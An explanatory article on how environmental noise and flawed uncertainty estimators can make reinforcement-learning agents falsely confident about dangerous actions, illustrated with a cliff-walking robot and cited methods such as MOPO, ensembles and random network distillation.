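# How environmental noise can make a learning agent falsely confident about dangerous actions

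## Two kinds of uncertainty, and agents that use one of them as a brake

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent tries actions and gradually learns which ones bring the most reward. Some agents also estimate how much they have yet to learn, and act cautiously where that estimate is high. The estimate is therefore part of the safety system, and if it is too low, the agent won't hold back when it should.

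Suppose a robot must cross a grid with a drop along one side. It can take a long detour or a short path beside the edge, where the wind sometimes blows it over. The puzzle comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which the short path is quicker and earns a higher reward if the robot doesn't fall, while the detour takes longer but makes a fall less likely. In the version used in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the short path earns 4.8 points on average and the long path always earns exactly 4. A robot that maximizes only its average reward should therefore take the short path, even though it will sometimes fall.

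Now suppose the robot has walked the ledge only a few times, on calm days, and the ledge's true average is 2. The robot still predicts 4.8. If it deducts more than 0.8 for its own ignorance, it goes the long way round. If it estimates its ignorance at close to zero, it deducts almost nothing and walks along the ledge.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here its square on the grid. An *action* is a move it can make there, and a *reward* is the number it gets back. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later ones counting for less, and the *value* of a state is the average return from there if the agent follows a given policy. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes the environment as a set of probabilities of reaching each possible next state, given the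 current state and action. The agent can't see these probabilities, so many agents fit a *learned model* to their data, which predicts the next state and the reward, and then plan by simulating runs through it.

### Randomness and ignorance

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcomes, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a slightly different speed each time it is accelerated with the same force. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and the right data would reduce it. Someone who knows only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms can reduce that uncertainty by weighing it.

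The robot on the ledge faces both kinds of uncertainty. Repeated walks can teach it whether the wind blows it over one time in five or one time in fifty, but not whether the next walk will end in a fall. Randomness like the wind's is called *environment noise*, and it can affect how the state changes, the rewards, what the agent observes, or how its body carries out an action.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model and on what the agent can observe. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data". A cliff grid in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) illustrates this. Each step costs 1 point and a fall costs 50. How slippery the ground is depends on hidden weather. The path along the edge is fairly safe on clear days, but on icy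 days some of six squares near the drop become dangerous, further west or further east depending on the kind of ice. An agent with no information about the weather can only learn the average over all days, so for that agent the slips are pure noise. An agent that receives weather readings can learn to predict much of this noise, but some remains because the readings for neighbouring kinds of ice overlap.

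Some researchers think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cause more confusion than they resolve. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the field uses each term for several different quantities. "Epistemic" has meant the spread of a model's parameters, the information a new observation would give about those parameters, and the drop in predictive uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. They point out that a value computed from finite data is at best an estimate of that drop, and can be very inaccurate.

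An *uncertainty estimator* is the part of a system that outputs a number for how uncertain the system is. That number can differ from the uncertainty that the agent's data justify, and the difference matters when the agent is beside a cliff. *False confidence* means that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is much lower than the data justify.

### Splitting the variance

One common way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from variance, the usual measure of spread. Let y be some outcome the agent wants to predict, and suppose it has several candidate models of the world, each with a certain probability. Then

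Var(y) = E[Var(y | model)] + Var(E[y | model])

where E stands for an average. To get the first term, take each model in turn, work out how widely the outcomes would scatter if that model were right, and average the answers. It is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. To get the second, take each model's average prediction and compute how far those predictions lie from one another. It is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

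Let y be 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose five equally probable models all put the chance of a fall at 20%. Each model implies a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the first term is 0.16, and the second is 0 because the models agree. Now suppose four of the models predict no fall and the fifth predicts a certain fall. Each model is certain of its prediction, so the first term is 0, but the models disagree, so the second is 0.16. The total is 0.16 in both cases, so a robot that uses only the total can't tell whether the outcome is random with known odds or its models disagree about what will happen.

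If all five models estimate a zero chance of a fall because their training data contains no gusts, both terms are 0. The formula is exact for any set of models, but it doesn't show whether those models are accurate.

In the ideal treatment, the set comes from a *posterior*, the probability distribution over possible models after the data have come in. The agent starts with a weight on each model. After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Say the robot has two models, a calm ledge with no falls and a windy ledge where one walk in five ends in a fall, and starts with half its weight on each. One walk without a fall lowers the windy model's weight to 44%, and ten lower it to 10%. A thousand walks on the long path change neither weight, since both models predict them equally well. Gillis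 and Trappenberg explain that with unlimited data of the right kind, the posterior settles on one answer and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. But nobody can compute the exact posterior except for the simplest neural networks.

Engineers mostly estimate epistemic uncertainty with an *ensemble*. They train several networks separately, each from a different random start, and use the spread of their predictions, called the *ensemble disagreement*, as the estimate. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which each network outputs an average and a spread. The mean of the spreads estimates the formula's aleatoric term, and the variance of the averages estimates its epistemic term. Engineers hope the networks will agree where the data constrain their predictions and disagree elsewhere, but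 ordinary training doesn't force them to disagree.

### Turning the number into caution

A *caution rule* converts the uncertainty estimate into behaviour. Several of the best-known rules come from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past experience and cannot try anything new. The learned model can be wrong outside the log, and a planner searching for high reward will find the places where the model overestimates it.

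*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts uncertainty from reward. The agent plans with r − λu in place of the reward r, where u is the estimated uncertainty of the state and action and λ sets how heavily uncertainty is penalized. This is the deduction that kept the robot off the ledge. The return that the agent computes under the penalty is guaranteed never to be higher than what it would really get, but only if u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere. *MOPO* states that the u it uses in practice is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

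The practical u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and Yu and colleagues chose it to capture both noise and ignorance. Later accounts often simplify this. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic, estimated by ensemble disagreement. That is true of some later methods, such as the one for real robots in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which penalises transitions with high epistemic uncertainty. But the original formula does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, and the difference matters when the environment is noisy.

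*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict cutoff where MOPO uses a penalty that grows with uncertainty. It classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown, using ensemble disagreement as the practical test. A simulated trajectory that reaches an unknown pair goes to a state called HALT, where the agent receives a large negative reward and stays. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's graded penalty, since it lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states.

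A third approach leaves the policy unchanged and adds a filter that can block its actions before they reach the motors. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use a filter that predicts the result of each proposed action. A fallback policy takes over if the action would bring the robot too close to a known failure, or to a transition whose estimated epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In their simplest example, they trained a model on images of a small simulated car, with no examples of the car entering one forbidden zone. When the model simulated the car driving into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot outside in the next frame, so a filter with no uncertainty check would have allowed the action.

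Asking for help is the natural rule when mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with a problem that no agent can solve alone. The agent must choose between two untried actions that it cannot tell apart, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The paper's agent asks a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike anything it has experienced. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots that plan with a language model, using a method designed to keep the number of requests small.

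Under the last rule, the agent plans for the worst case. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) collects the most probable models in its posterior until their combined weight exceeds a chosen threshold, say 95%, and then picks the policy whose worst result among those models is best. It also hands some decisions to a mentor. Variants that need less compute sample a handful of models and plan for the worst few.

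The two-model robot shows how this rule can stop restraining the agent. The windy model stays in the set through thirteen walks along the ledge without a fall. After the fourteenth, its weight drops to about 4%, the calm model passes 95% by itself, and the agent plans as though there were no wind. If the wind really causes a fall on one walk in five, fourteen walks in a row without a fall happen about 4% of the time, so the agent's mistake here would be rare bad luck. A faulty estimator, however, can produce the same result without the fourteen walks.

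Exploring agents use the same uncertainty estimate with the opposite sign. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds epistemic uncertainty to the predicted reward, so that the agent heads towards what it doesn't know. Cohen and Hutter took the idea for their pessimistic agent from an optimistic one, which plans for the best model in its set to encourage exploration. When the uncertainty estimate is too low, an explorer misses something worth finding, but a cautious agent acts without caution.

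### How noise could lead to a fall

The worry is that noise will make the agent less cautious. Randomness carries the agent into states it would not have chosen to visit, so its data cover more of the environment. The estimator then produces a lower estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which relaxes the caution rule, and the agent takes a dangerous action it has hardly ever tried.

Like wind, *forced exploration* can start the chain. This is the common practice of making an agent take a random action some of the time, for instance on one step in ten, regardless of which action it would otherwise choose.

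The chain is plausible because *state coverage*, how many of the possible situations appear in the training data, differs from *action coverage*, how often the agent tried each action in each situation. Gusts may have blown a robot all over the grid, so that it has stood beside the drop hundreds of times but has set off along the ledge only twice. An estimator that responds mainly to how familiar the square looks would assign low uncertainty to both stepping back and stepping along the ledge. If the agent then takes an action whose expected harm outweighs its gain because the estimated uncertainty was low, the behaviour is *reckless*, a description that implies no motive.

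Every step in this chain can fail. For example, noise can reduce coverage instead of widening it. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021) includes a two-by-six cliff grid where wind pushes the agent downwards with 20% probability along the edge. The agent fell so often that it seldom reached the squares at the top right. It therefore had less data about them, and its epistemic uncertainty estimate was correctly higher there.

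An agent's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty may not fall as it collects more data. Charpentier and colleagues require that an agent trained longer in one environment become more epistemically confident about states from that environment. They report that, of the four kinds of estimator they examine, only evidential networks meet this requirement. These networks directly output the parameters of an uncertainty distribution.

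The caution rule may not relax either, and may even become stricter. MOPO's original penalty grows with the standard deviation that the networks predict, and a windier ledge produces more scatter for them to predict. Under that rule, noise alone should push the robot away from the edge, even if its epistemic uncertainty has fallen to zero.

Low uncertainty removes the brake, but it does harm only when the agent also overestimates how good a dangerous action is. A robot that has fallen off a ledge two hundred times may be very confident that the ledge is dangerous, and therefore take the long way round.

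## Predicting what noise should do to an agent's uncertainty

Suppose two robots each walk the ledge four times, one in light wind and one in strong wind. The second robot should be less sure of the ledge's average reward, because its four results scatter more. So when the amount of data is fixed, noise makes an agent more uncertain, which is the opposite of false confidence. Noise can lower an agent's uncertainty only in some other way, such as by causing the agent to get more data or to misjudge how good its data are.

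### What a noisy observation is worth

Let the robot's belief about the ledge's average reward start as a bell curve with variance t². Each walk gives a reward that scatters around the true average with variance s², independently of the other walks. After n walks, the variance of the robot's posterior is

1 / (1/t² + n/s²)

The bottom of the fraction adds up information. The starting belief contributes 1/t² and each walk contributes 1/s², so a walk in strong wind contributes less. With t² = 1, the formula gives:

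| Walks (n) | Noise variance (s²) | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.059 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.024 |

When the noise variance quadruples and the robot still takes four walks, its posterior variance rises from 0.059 to 0.20. Sixteen walks bring it back to 0.059, and forty bring it down to 0.024. More noise therefore leaves the robot less uncertain only if it causes the number of walks to grow by a larger factor than the noise variance.

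The same calculation works when some places are noisier than others. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives the posterior for linear regression, in which each observation is weighted by the inverse of the noise variance at the point where the agent made it. If every action has its own unknown average, unrelated to the others, then n for each action is the number of trials of that action alone.

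At least one practical estimator gives lower epistemic uncertainty as n grows, as it should. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training real robots safely, includes a test of models trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of the data covering one region of states and actions. The estimated uncertainty on the same 50 held-out trajectories was highest at 10% and lowest at 100%. The test varied only the amount of data, so it doesn't show how the estimate would respond to more noise.

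### Whether noise brings in enough extra data

Noise often leads agents to visit more states. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that larger random disturbances to an agent's actions generally widened its state coverage. But visiting more states doesn't necessarily mean trying each action more often. In *Neetyabhas* (2026), which trains agents to set public policy in a simulation, the agents with noise in both states and actions covered the most states over 750 exploration episodes. Two other agents, one with noise only in its states and one with no added noise, covered the most state-action pairs.

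In some systems, noise can never improve coverage by enough to outweigh the variance it adds. One example is a system whose next state is *a* times its present state, plus a deliberate push, plus noise. To learn *a*, the agent needs the state to move well away from zero. Noise moves the state, but it also makes the next reading less precise. *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026) uses a change of units that makes this clear. If we measure the state in multiples of the noise's standard deviation, the noise always has size one. Only the push then depends on the noise's original size, and it is smaller in these units when the noise is larger.

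So without any deliberate push, doubling the noise doesn't change how hard a is to learn, but with pushes of a fixed size, more noise slows learning. For a = 0.8 and pushes with variance 1, each step adds about 281 units of information about a (measured by 1/s², as above) when the noise variance is 0.01, and about 5.6 when it is 1. However strong the noise gets, each step still adds more than about 2.8 units, because the noise itself keeps the state moving.

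Simulations in *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (2026) are consistent with this. Controllers built from the learned models stabilized the system more reliably after longer observation and stronger deliberate excitation, though extra excitation brought diminishing returns. They were less reliable when the noise was stronger.

Forced exploration is more like the push than the noise. The agent knows which action it took, so a random choice gives it another trial of that action without making the action's outcomes more scattered. Forced exploration is the kind of randomness most likely to lower the agent's uncertainty, and the lower uncertainty is correct for the actions it has tried.

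### When noise hides which action is dangerous

Random actions cause more trouble when the agent doesn't know they happened. Suppose the robot has four actions on some square. One causes a fall 10% of the time and the other three never do. With probability q = 0.4, a fault in the motors replaces the intended action with one drawn at random from all four, and the robot's log records only what it intended. A randomly drawn action causes a fall 2.5% of the time, so the recorded fall rates are

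dangerous action: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 7%

each safe action: 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 1%

The gap is now 6 points instead of 10. The fault adds the same amount to every action's average, so every gap between actions shrinks to 1 − q times its original size.

This holds even if the replacement isn't random, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's intended action. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) studies a setting where an adversary substitutes the worst possible action with some limited probability. If that happened 40% of the time on this square, the recorded rates would be 10% and 4%, still 6 points apart. A replacement that depends on the intended action can shrink the gap more. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, test exploring agents on a chain of states where a move can flip into its opposite with probability 0.2.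 These flips leave 60% of the gap between moving left and moving right, and flipping half the time would eliminate it.

A smaller gap also takes more trials to detect. For the gap between the dangerous action and a safe one to equal two standard errors, the robot needs about 36 trials of each action if the motors work, and about 83 if they have the fault.

Now suppose an engineer repairs the motors before the robot goes into service. With the repaired motors, the dangerous action causes a fall 10% of the time, but the robot still estimates 7% from data collected with the faulty ones. Its posterior may be very narrow, and may even be correct for the faulty motors. More data from those motors would only narrow it further. If the robot has a rule against any action with an estimated fall rate above 8%, it will allow the dangerous one.

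A robot that learns only total rewards is better protected, because noise shrinks its estimates of gains along with losses, and the ranking of actions on a single step stays the same. This protection fails when some of the numbers come from outside the robot's log. Suppose a fall loses 50 points and the designer has told the robot that the dangerous action saves 4 points. The robot estimates from its log that the action raises the chance of a fall by 6 percentage points, for an expected loss of 3 points, so it takes the action even though the true expected loss is 5 points.

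Over several steps, noise can also make the robot too cautious. Near a drop, faulty motors are dangerous whatever action the robot chooses, so it learns to avoid squares that are harmless once the motors work. Someone who sees it avoid those squares could easily conclude that it is cautious in general.

The best remedy is to log the action that the motors carried out. The fault then works like forced exploration, and the gaps between the actions' recorded rates don't shrink. If that's impossible but q is known, the designer can undo the dilution. The four recorded rates average 2.5%, and (7% − 0.4 × 2.5%) / 0.6 recovers the original 10%. The division also magnifies any sampling error in the 7% by a factor of about 1.7.

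Some experimental evidence supports the idea that noise blurs differences without destroying them. In *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of small test environments, random transitions on as few as 2% of steps clearly lowered scores during training. Scores in later evaluation runs fell less, and the agents had still learned well.

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) studied agents trained in quiet environments and tested in noisy ones. They built 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and made some noisy by adding random numbers to the transition probabilities, so that previously impossible moves became possible. In many cases, agents trained without this noise beat agents trained with it, even though the test was noisy. The noise-trained agents tended to win where the two groups had explored different state-action pairs. This fits the formula, because noise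 helped when it supplied data the agent would otherwise have lacked. But the study compared rewards, not uncertainty estimates, and going from noisy training to quiet use is a different change.

An agent that correctly judges which squares are safe can still slip off a safe one. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods for safe exploration learn which states are safe but typically neglect random transitions. Their robot is given the probability of each slip in advance. It counts a state as safe only if it can get there and back without leaving the states it believes to be safe.

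### Assuming too little noise

The posterior formula gives the correct variance only if the value of s² is correct. Suppose the true noise variance is 1, but the robot assumes 0.25. After four walks it computes a posterior variance of 0.059, when the correct value is 0.20, about 3.4 times larger. The robot also gives its four results too much weight, which raises the expected squared error of its prediction from 0.20 to about 0.225.

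The ratio grows with more data but can't exceed 4, the factor by which the robot misjudged the noise. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) proves the general version of this bound for Gaussian processes, which fit smooth functions to data and give a variance at every point. If one set of noise variances is higher than another by at most a factor of C, the posterior variance is also higher by at most a factor of C.

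Assuming one noise level for the whole environment can easily lead to this mistake. If 95% of the robot's readings come from sheltered ground with a noise variance of 0.21, and 5% come from the ledge with a variance of 1, the pooled variance is about 0.25. That is about right for the sheltered ground but only a quarter of the true value for the ledge.

Surprising results can't correct the error if the assumed noise is fixed. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) notes that the posterior variance in such a model doesn't depend on the observed values. The robot will have the same variance after four walks that each earn 5 points as after four walks that include a fall that loses 50 points, although the average it predicts will differ.

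The obvious fix is to learn the noise from the data as well. Ma and Lee do this for rewards with a Normal-Gamma prior, which covers both the average and the noise variance, and they find that it adapts more smoothly than a prior with fixed noise. However, a few identical rewards can make its uncertainty very small. Suppose the prior starts with a variance of 1 for the average and is very open to correction, with both of its adjustable parameters set to 0.01. Four rewards that average zero, with a mean squared deviation of 1, reduce that variance to 0.17, while four rewards of exactly zero reduce it to 0.0008.

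So a robot that has walked the ledge on four still days can become almost certain of the average, because its results hardly varied. Ma and Lee prove that this collapse in uncertainty can make their exploring agent fail when the environment is deterministic or nearly so. They suggest small prior parameters as a partial remedy, since these keep the agent's predictions close to its data. A cautious agent seems to need larger ones. In the example above, parameters of 1 instead of 0.01 would have left a variance of 0.067, still low but about eighty times higher.

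A starting variance t² that is too small does similar harm. Ma and Lee construct a two-option problem where a confidently wrong prior will, with high probability, make their agent keep picking the worse option for an unlimited number of steps.

When the noise level is uncertain, guessing high is safer. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) proves that certain agents designed for bell-curve rewards still perform well when the rewards are actually yes-or-no outcomes, if the prior and the assumed noise are wide enough. Guessing high makes the robot take some unnecessary detours, but these are less harmful than the fall that guessing low can cause.

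### Counting the same evidence twice

A posterior also becomes too narrow when the agent treats repeated or related observations as independent, which makes n too large. Suppose the robot takes all forty of its walks on one day, and half of the noise variance comes from the weather they share. The formula for independent walks gives a posterior variance of 0.024, but the correct value is about 0.34. That is larger than the variance after four walks on four separate days.

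Many agents keep their past experiences in a *replay buffer* and train on each one many times to learn more from the same data. But if the robot replays four walks ten times each and counts every replay as a new walk, its posterior variance is 0.024 when it should be 0.20.

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) reports this problem in an exploring agent. The agent was tested on DeepSea, a grid where it drops one row at each step and must make the correct move every time to reach a reward in the far corner. It measured its uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of reward predictors, and sought out states where uncertainty was high. Plain replay ruined the uncertainty estimates, and the agent did worse than with no replay.

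O'Donoghue fixed this by adding noise, storing a small random number for each ensemble member with each experience and training that member to predict the reward plus its own number. With this change, the agent with replay was about four times as data-efficient as the one without it, but it may have been slightly less reliable. On a grid 100 rows deep, it reached the goal in 93 of 100 runs, compared with 99 without replay.

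The ledge example shows why this works. Suppose each model in a very large ensemble of simple models starts from its own guess, drawn from the robot's prior, and fits the same four rewards with a noise variance of 1. The different starting guesses alone produce a spread of 0.04, a fifth of the correct 0.20. If each model instead fits its own copy of the rewards, with added noise of variance 1, that noise contributes another 0.16 and brings the total to 0.20. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that this match holds for linear regression in general, if the added noise has the same variance as the real noise and each observation gets the right weight. With neither the random starting guesses nor the added noise, all the models would find the same answer and the spread would be zero.

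*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) analyses the version with random starting guesses and no added noise. It shows that this version generally underestimates the posterior variance, although it is exact for parameters that the data do not constrain. The training formula also requires the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, so an engineer who misjudges the noise variance builds that error into every member of the ensemble.

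O'Donoghue stored the random numbers, so each one stays with its experience, and the disagreement among the ensemble's members shrinks only when real data arrive. If the agent drew fresh numbers at each replay, they would average out, and the members would come to agree after enough repetitions.

This noise was added artificially to the training targets and didn't come from the environment. O'Donoghue also tested only an exploring agent, not a cautious one. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) later used uncertainty to choose which experiences to replay, based on how much the agent can expect to learn from them, weighing epistemic against aleatoric uncertainty.

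### Being ignorant and having something to learn

Noise should affect an uncertainty estimate differently depending on whether an agent uses it to explore or to be cautious. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) considers an agent that can keep trying an option with an unknown average reward or give it up for a fixed salary. The salary at which the agent is indifferent equals the option's expected reward plus a bonus for the value of the chance to learn. Piray proves that noisier observations never increase this bonus if the agent's present uncertainty stays the same.

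To prove this, suppose one agent gets clean observations and another gets the same observations with added noise. The first agent could add such noise itself and then follow the second agent's strategy, so it can always do at least as well.

Noisier observations still leave the robot more uncertain. If it starts with a variance of 1 and makes a single observation, its variance falls to 0.2 when the noise variance is 0.25, to 0.5 when the noise variance is 1, and only to 0.9 when the noise variance is 9. A cautious robot therefore has good reason to stay wary of the noisiest option, even though an explorer may have good reason to ignore it because it teaches so little.

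Piray contrasts this noise, which he calls *stochasticity*, with *volatility*, where the option's true average drifts over time. Drift also makes the agent more uncertain, but it never lowers the exploration bonus, because there is always something new to learn. Drift also limits how certain the agent should become. If the ledge's average shifts by a variance of 0.01 between walks and the noise variance is 1, the posterior variance settles near 0.095, no matter how many walks the robot takes.

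Standard exploration methods don't make this distinction, which hurt their performance in Piray's simulations. With four options that differed mainly in how noisy they were, two common methods that explore wherever uncertainty is high lost about 100 and 105 points relative to the best possible choices. An agent that never explored on purpose lost 85, and Piray's own method lost 74. He also tested an agent that couldn't learn how noisy its options were, and so attributed most of the scatter to drift. It explored the noisy options 2.6 times as often as an agent that could distinguish noise from drift. Underestimating noise therefore doesn't always produce false confidence, though it did for the robot above, which had no other way to explain the scatter.

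The distinction matters for caution because some estimators described as measuring epistemic uncertainty actually measure how much there is to learn. One option Ma and Lee offer is *mutual information*, which is how much the next observation is expected to reveal. For the ledge, it equals half the natural logarithm of 1 + (posterior variance / noise variance). After four walks, it is 0.106 with a noise variance of 0.25. With a noise variance of 1, it falls to 0.091, although the robot's posterior variance is 3.4 times higher. With a noise variance of 100, it is only 0.005, even though the robot has learned almost nothing and its posterior variance is still 0.96. If a caution rule deducts points in proportion to mutual information, the penalty for walking the ledge in a gale will be close to zero.

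## Counting the data behind each action, not just each state

Wind can carry a robot to the edge of a drop thousands of times, yet the robot may rarely try the one action that is dangerous there. Suppose it reaches the edge 10,000 times and has four possible actions. Three lead back to safe ground, and the fourth is a shortcut along the ledge. The robot avoids the shortcut, but forced exploration makes it act at random on 10% of steps. It picks the shortcut on about a quarter of those 1,000 random steps, so it tries that action about 250 times and the safe actions about 9,750 times.

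Suppose also that the shortcut causes a fall once in 500 tries on average, and the other actions never do. The chance of no fall in 250 tries is (499/500)^250, or about 61%. If only 1% of steps are random, the robot tries the shortcut about 25 times, and the chance of no fall rises to about 95%. In either case, the robot will probably record 10,000 visits to the edge without a fall.

### Two ways of counting

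The simplest novelty score is 1/√n, where n counts past experiences. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, give it as an example of a bonus for exploring agents, with n counting how often the agent has taken a particular action in a particular state. If n counts only visits to the state, the score at the edge is much lower:

| Random steps | Tries of the shortcut | Chance of no fall | Score by state | Score by state and action |
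|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 250 | 61% | 0.01 | 0.063 |
| 100% | 2,500 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The score by state stays at 0.01 while the number of tries grows a hundredfold. Stronger wind lowers both scores, because a wind that doubles the visits also doubles the tries. But a robot that takes no random steps never tries the shortcut, however often the wind brings it to the edge, and its score by state still falls towards zero.

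Suppose a fall loses the robot 1,000 points and the shortcut saves it 1 point per trip. The expected loss from falls is 2 points per trip, so the robot should go the long way round. An agent that uses the recorded rate, 0 falls in 250 tries, expects no loss and takes the shortcut. Over 10,000 trips it would save 10,000 points and lose about 20,000 to falls.

An agent that takes the number of tries into account does better. Suppose it starts with a *uniform prior*, which treats every fall rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n tries without a fall, the average of its posterior is 1/(n + 2). That is 1/252 after 250 tries, for an expected loss of about 4 points, and 1/27 after 25 tries, for an expected loss of about 37 points. The agent declines the shortcut in both cases. It doesn't need an extra penalty for uncertainty, because its average still includes fall rates that the data haven't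 ruled out.

This protection depends on the prior and on luck. With the uniform prior, the agent accepts the shortcut after 999 tries without a fall, which has about a 14% chance of happening. With a prior that favours low fall rates, it accepts the shortcut sooner. If that prior averages one fall in 1,000 tries and counts as much as 1,000 observed tries, 250 tries without a fall reduce the expected loss to 0.8 points, and the agent takes the shortcut. Ruling out a fall rate of 1 in 1,000 with any confidence takes thousands of tries.

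Many agents use a penalty instead, as MOPO does. Suppose the robot predicts a gain of 1 point from the shortcut and deducts λ times its novelty score. If it counts by state, it declines the shortcut only when λ is above 100. If it counts by state and action, with 250 tries, it declines when λ is above 16. One reasonable choice for λ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single trip, about 45 points, which makes the penalty equal to one standard error of the average loss. The robot then deducts 0.45 points if it counts by state, and walks along the ledge. If it counts by state and action, it deducts 2.8 points and stays off. However, the robot can't learn that the standard deviation is 45 from a log without falls.

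### What each kind of randomness adds to the log

The number of times an agent tries an action in a state equals the number of visits to that state multiplied by the share of those visits on which it takes the action. Wind brings the robot to the edge more often, but the robot's policy still determines what it does there. *Random starts*, where the designer begins each run in a randomly chosen state, also change the number of visits. They add trials of an avoided action only if the designer picks the first action at random too.

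Forced exploration mainly changes the share of visits to a state in which the agent takes a given action. If a proportion ε of steps are random and there are K actions, an action the agent would otherwise avoid gets a share of ε/K, which is 2.5% in the example. Forced exploration does much less for state coverage, because reaching a remote state may take several avoided actions in a row. A particular sequence of five would occur about once in 100 million attempts. Wind can carry the agent to remote states, where random steps make it try actions it would otherwise avoid, so the two together can produce data that neither would produce alone.

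*Sticky actions* are a form of noise in which the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They can widen state coverage by carrying the robot past the place where it meant to turn. Their effect on action coverage depends on the robot's previous action. Suppose repeats happen 25% of the time, the shortcut runs east, and the robot was trying to move east just before 40% of its arrivals at the edge. The motors then carry out the shortcut on 10% of visits, or 1,000 times. If the robot never tries to move east just before it arrives, sticky actions add no tries of the shortcut. If the log records only intended actions, the 1,000 tries appear under the wrong actions, as they would with faulty motors.

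### When one action provides evidence about another

Counting every action separately can be too strict. Suppose the shortcut is dangerous only because of gusts, which strike on one step in 500 whatever the robot does and are harmless on safe ground. The 10,000 visits then include about 20 gusts. If the robot can detect them, and its model correctly predicts that a gust on the ledge causes a fall, it can estimate the danger with a standard error of about 22% without trying the shortcut. But if the falls come from loose stones on the ledge, the 9,750 safe steps contain no information about them. The designer can't tell from the number of visits which of these is true, and has to know something about the cause.

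Most robots can't use exact counts because they almost never encounter the same state twice. Rezaeifar and colleagues mention two workarounds, estimating how densely the data cover each region and grouping similar inputs under a shared code. A third option is to use a neural network, which applies what it learned from one input to similar inputs. This is useful if inputs count as similar only when both the state and the action are similar. If the network also treats different actions as similar because they occur in similar states, it has the same flaw as counting by state.

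### Novelty scores from random networks

*Random network distillation*, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 to encourage exploration, replaces counting with a prediction task. One network has random weights that never change. A second network trains on the agent's data to predict the first network's output. It should predict well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its squared error serves as a novelty score.

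Many versions give the networks only the state. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) calls this choice "very common, but arbitrary". At the edge, such a version gives all four actions the same low score.

In 2021, Rezaeifar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of giving the estimator the action as well as the state, using the log of a simulated two-legged walker. They kept the states fixed and compared the scores of the logged actions with those of random actions, actions shuffled between states, and logged actions with noise added. The scores differed little, so the estimator behaved much like one that received only the state.

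A network that compresses an action and then reconstructs it using the state worked better. Its reconstruction errors were mostly higher for the substitutes than for the logged actions, and they rose with the amount of added noise.

Their paper also explains why an offline agent must subtract the novelty score from the value of the next action rather than from the logged action's reward. The agent estimates the value of a logged action by adding its reward to the value of the best action in the next state. That best action may be one that nobody has tried, and the network may greatly overestimate its value. Unlike an agent that is still exploring, an offline agent can't correct the overestimate by trying the action, though on a ledge trying it can mean a fall. Subtracting the score from the logged action's reward does almost nothing, because logged actions have low scores.

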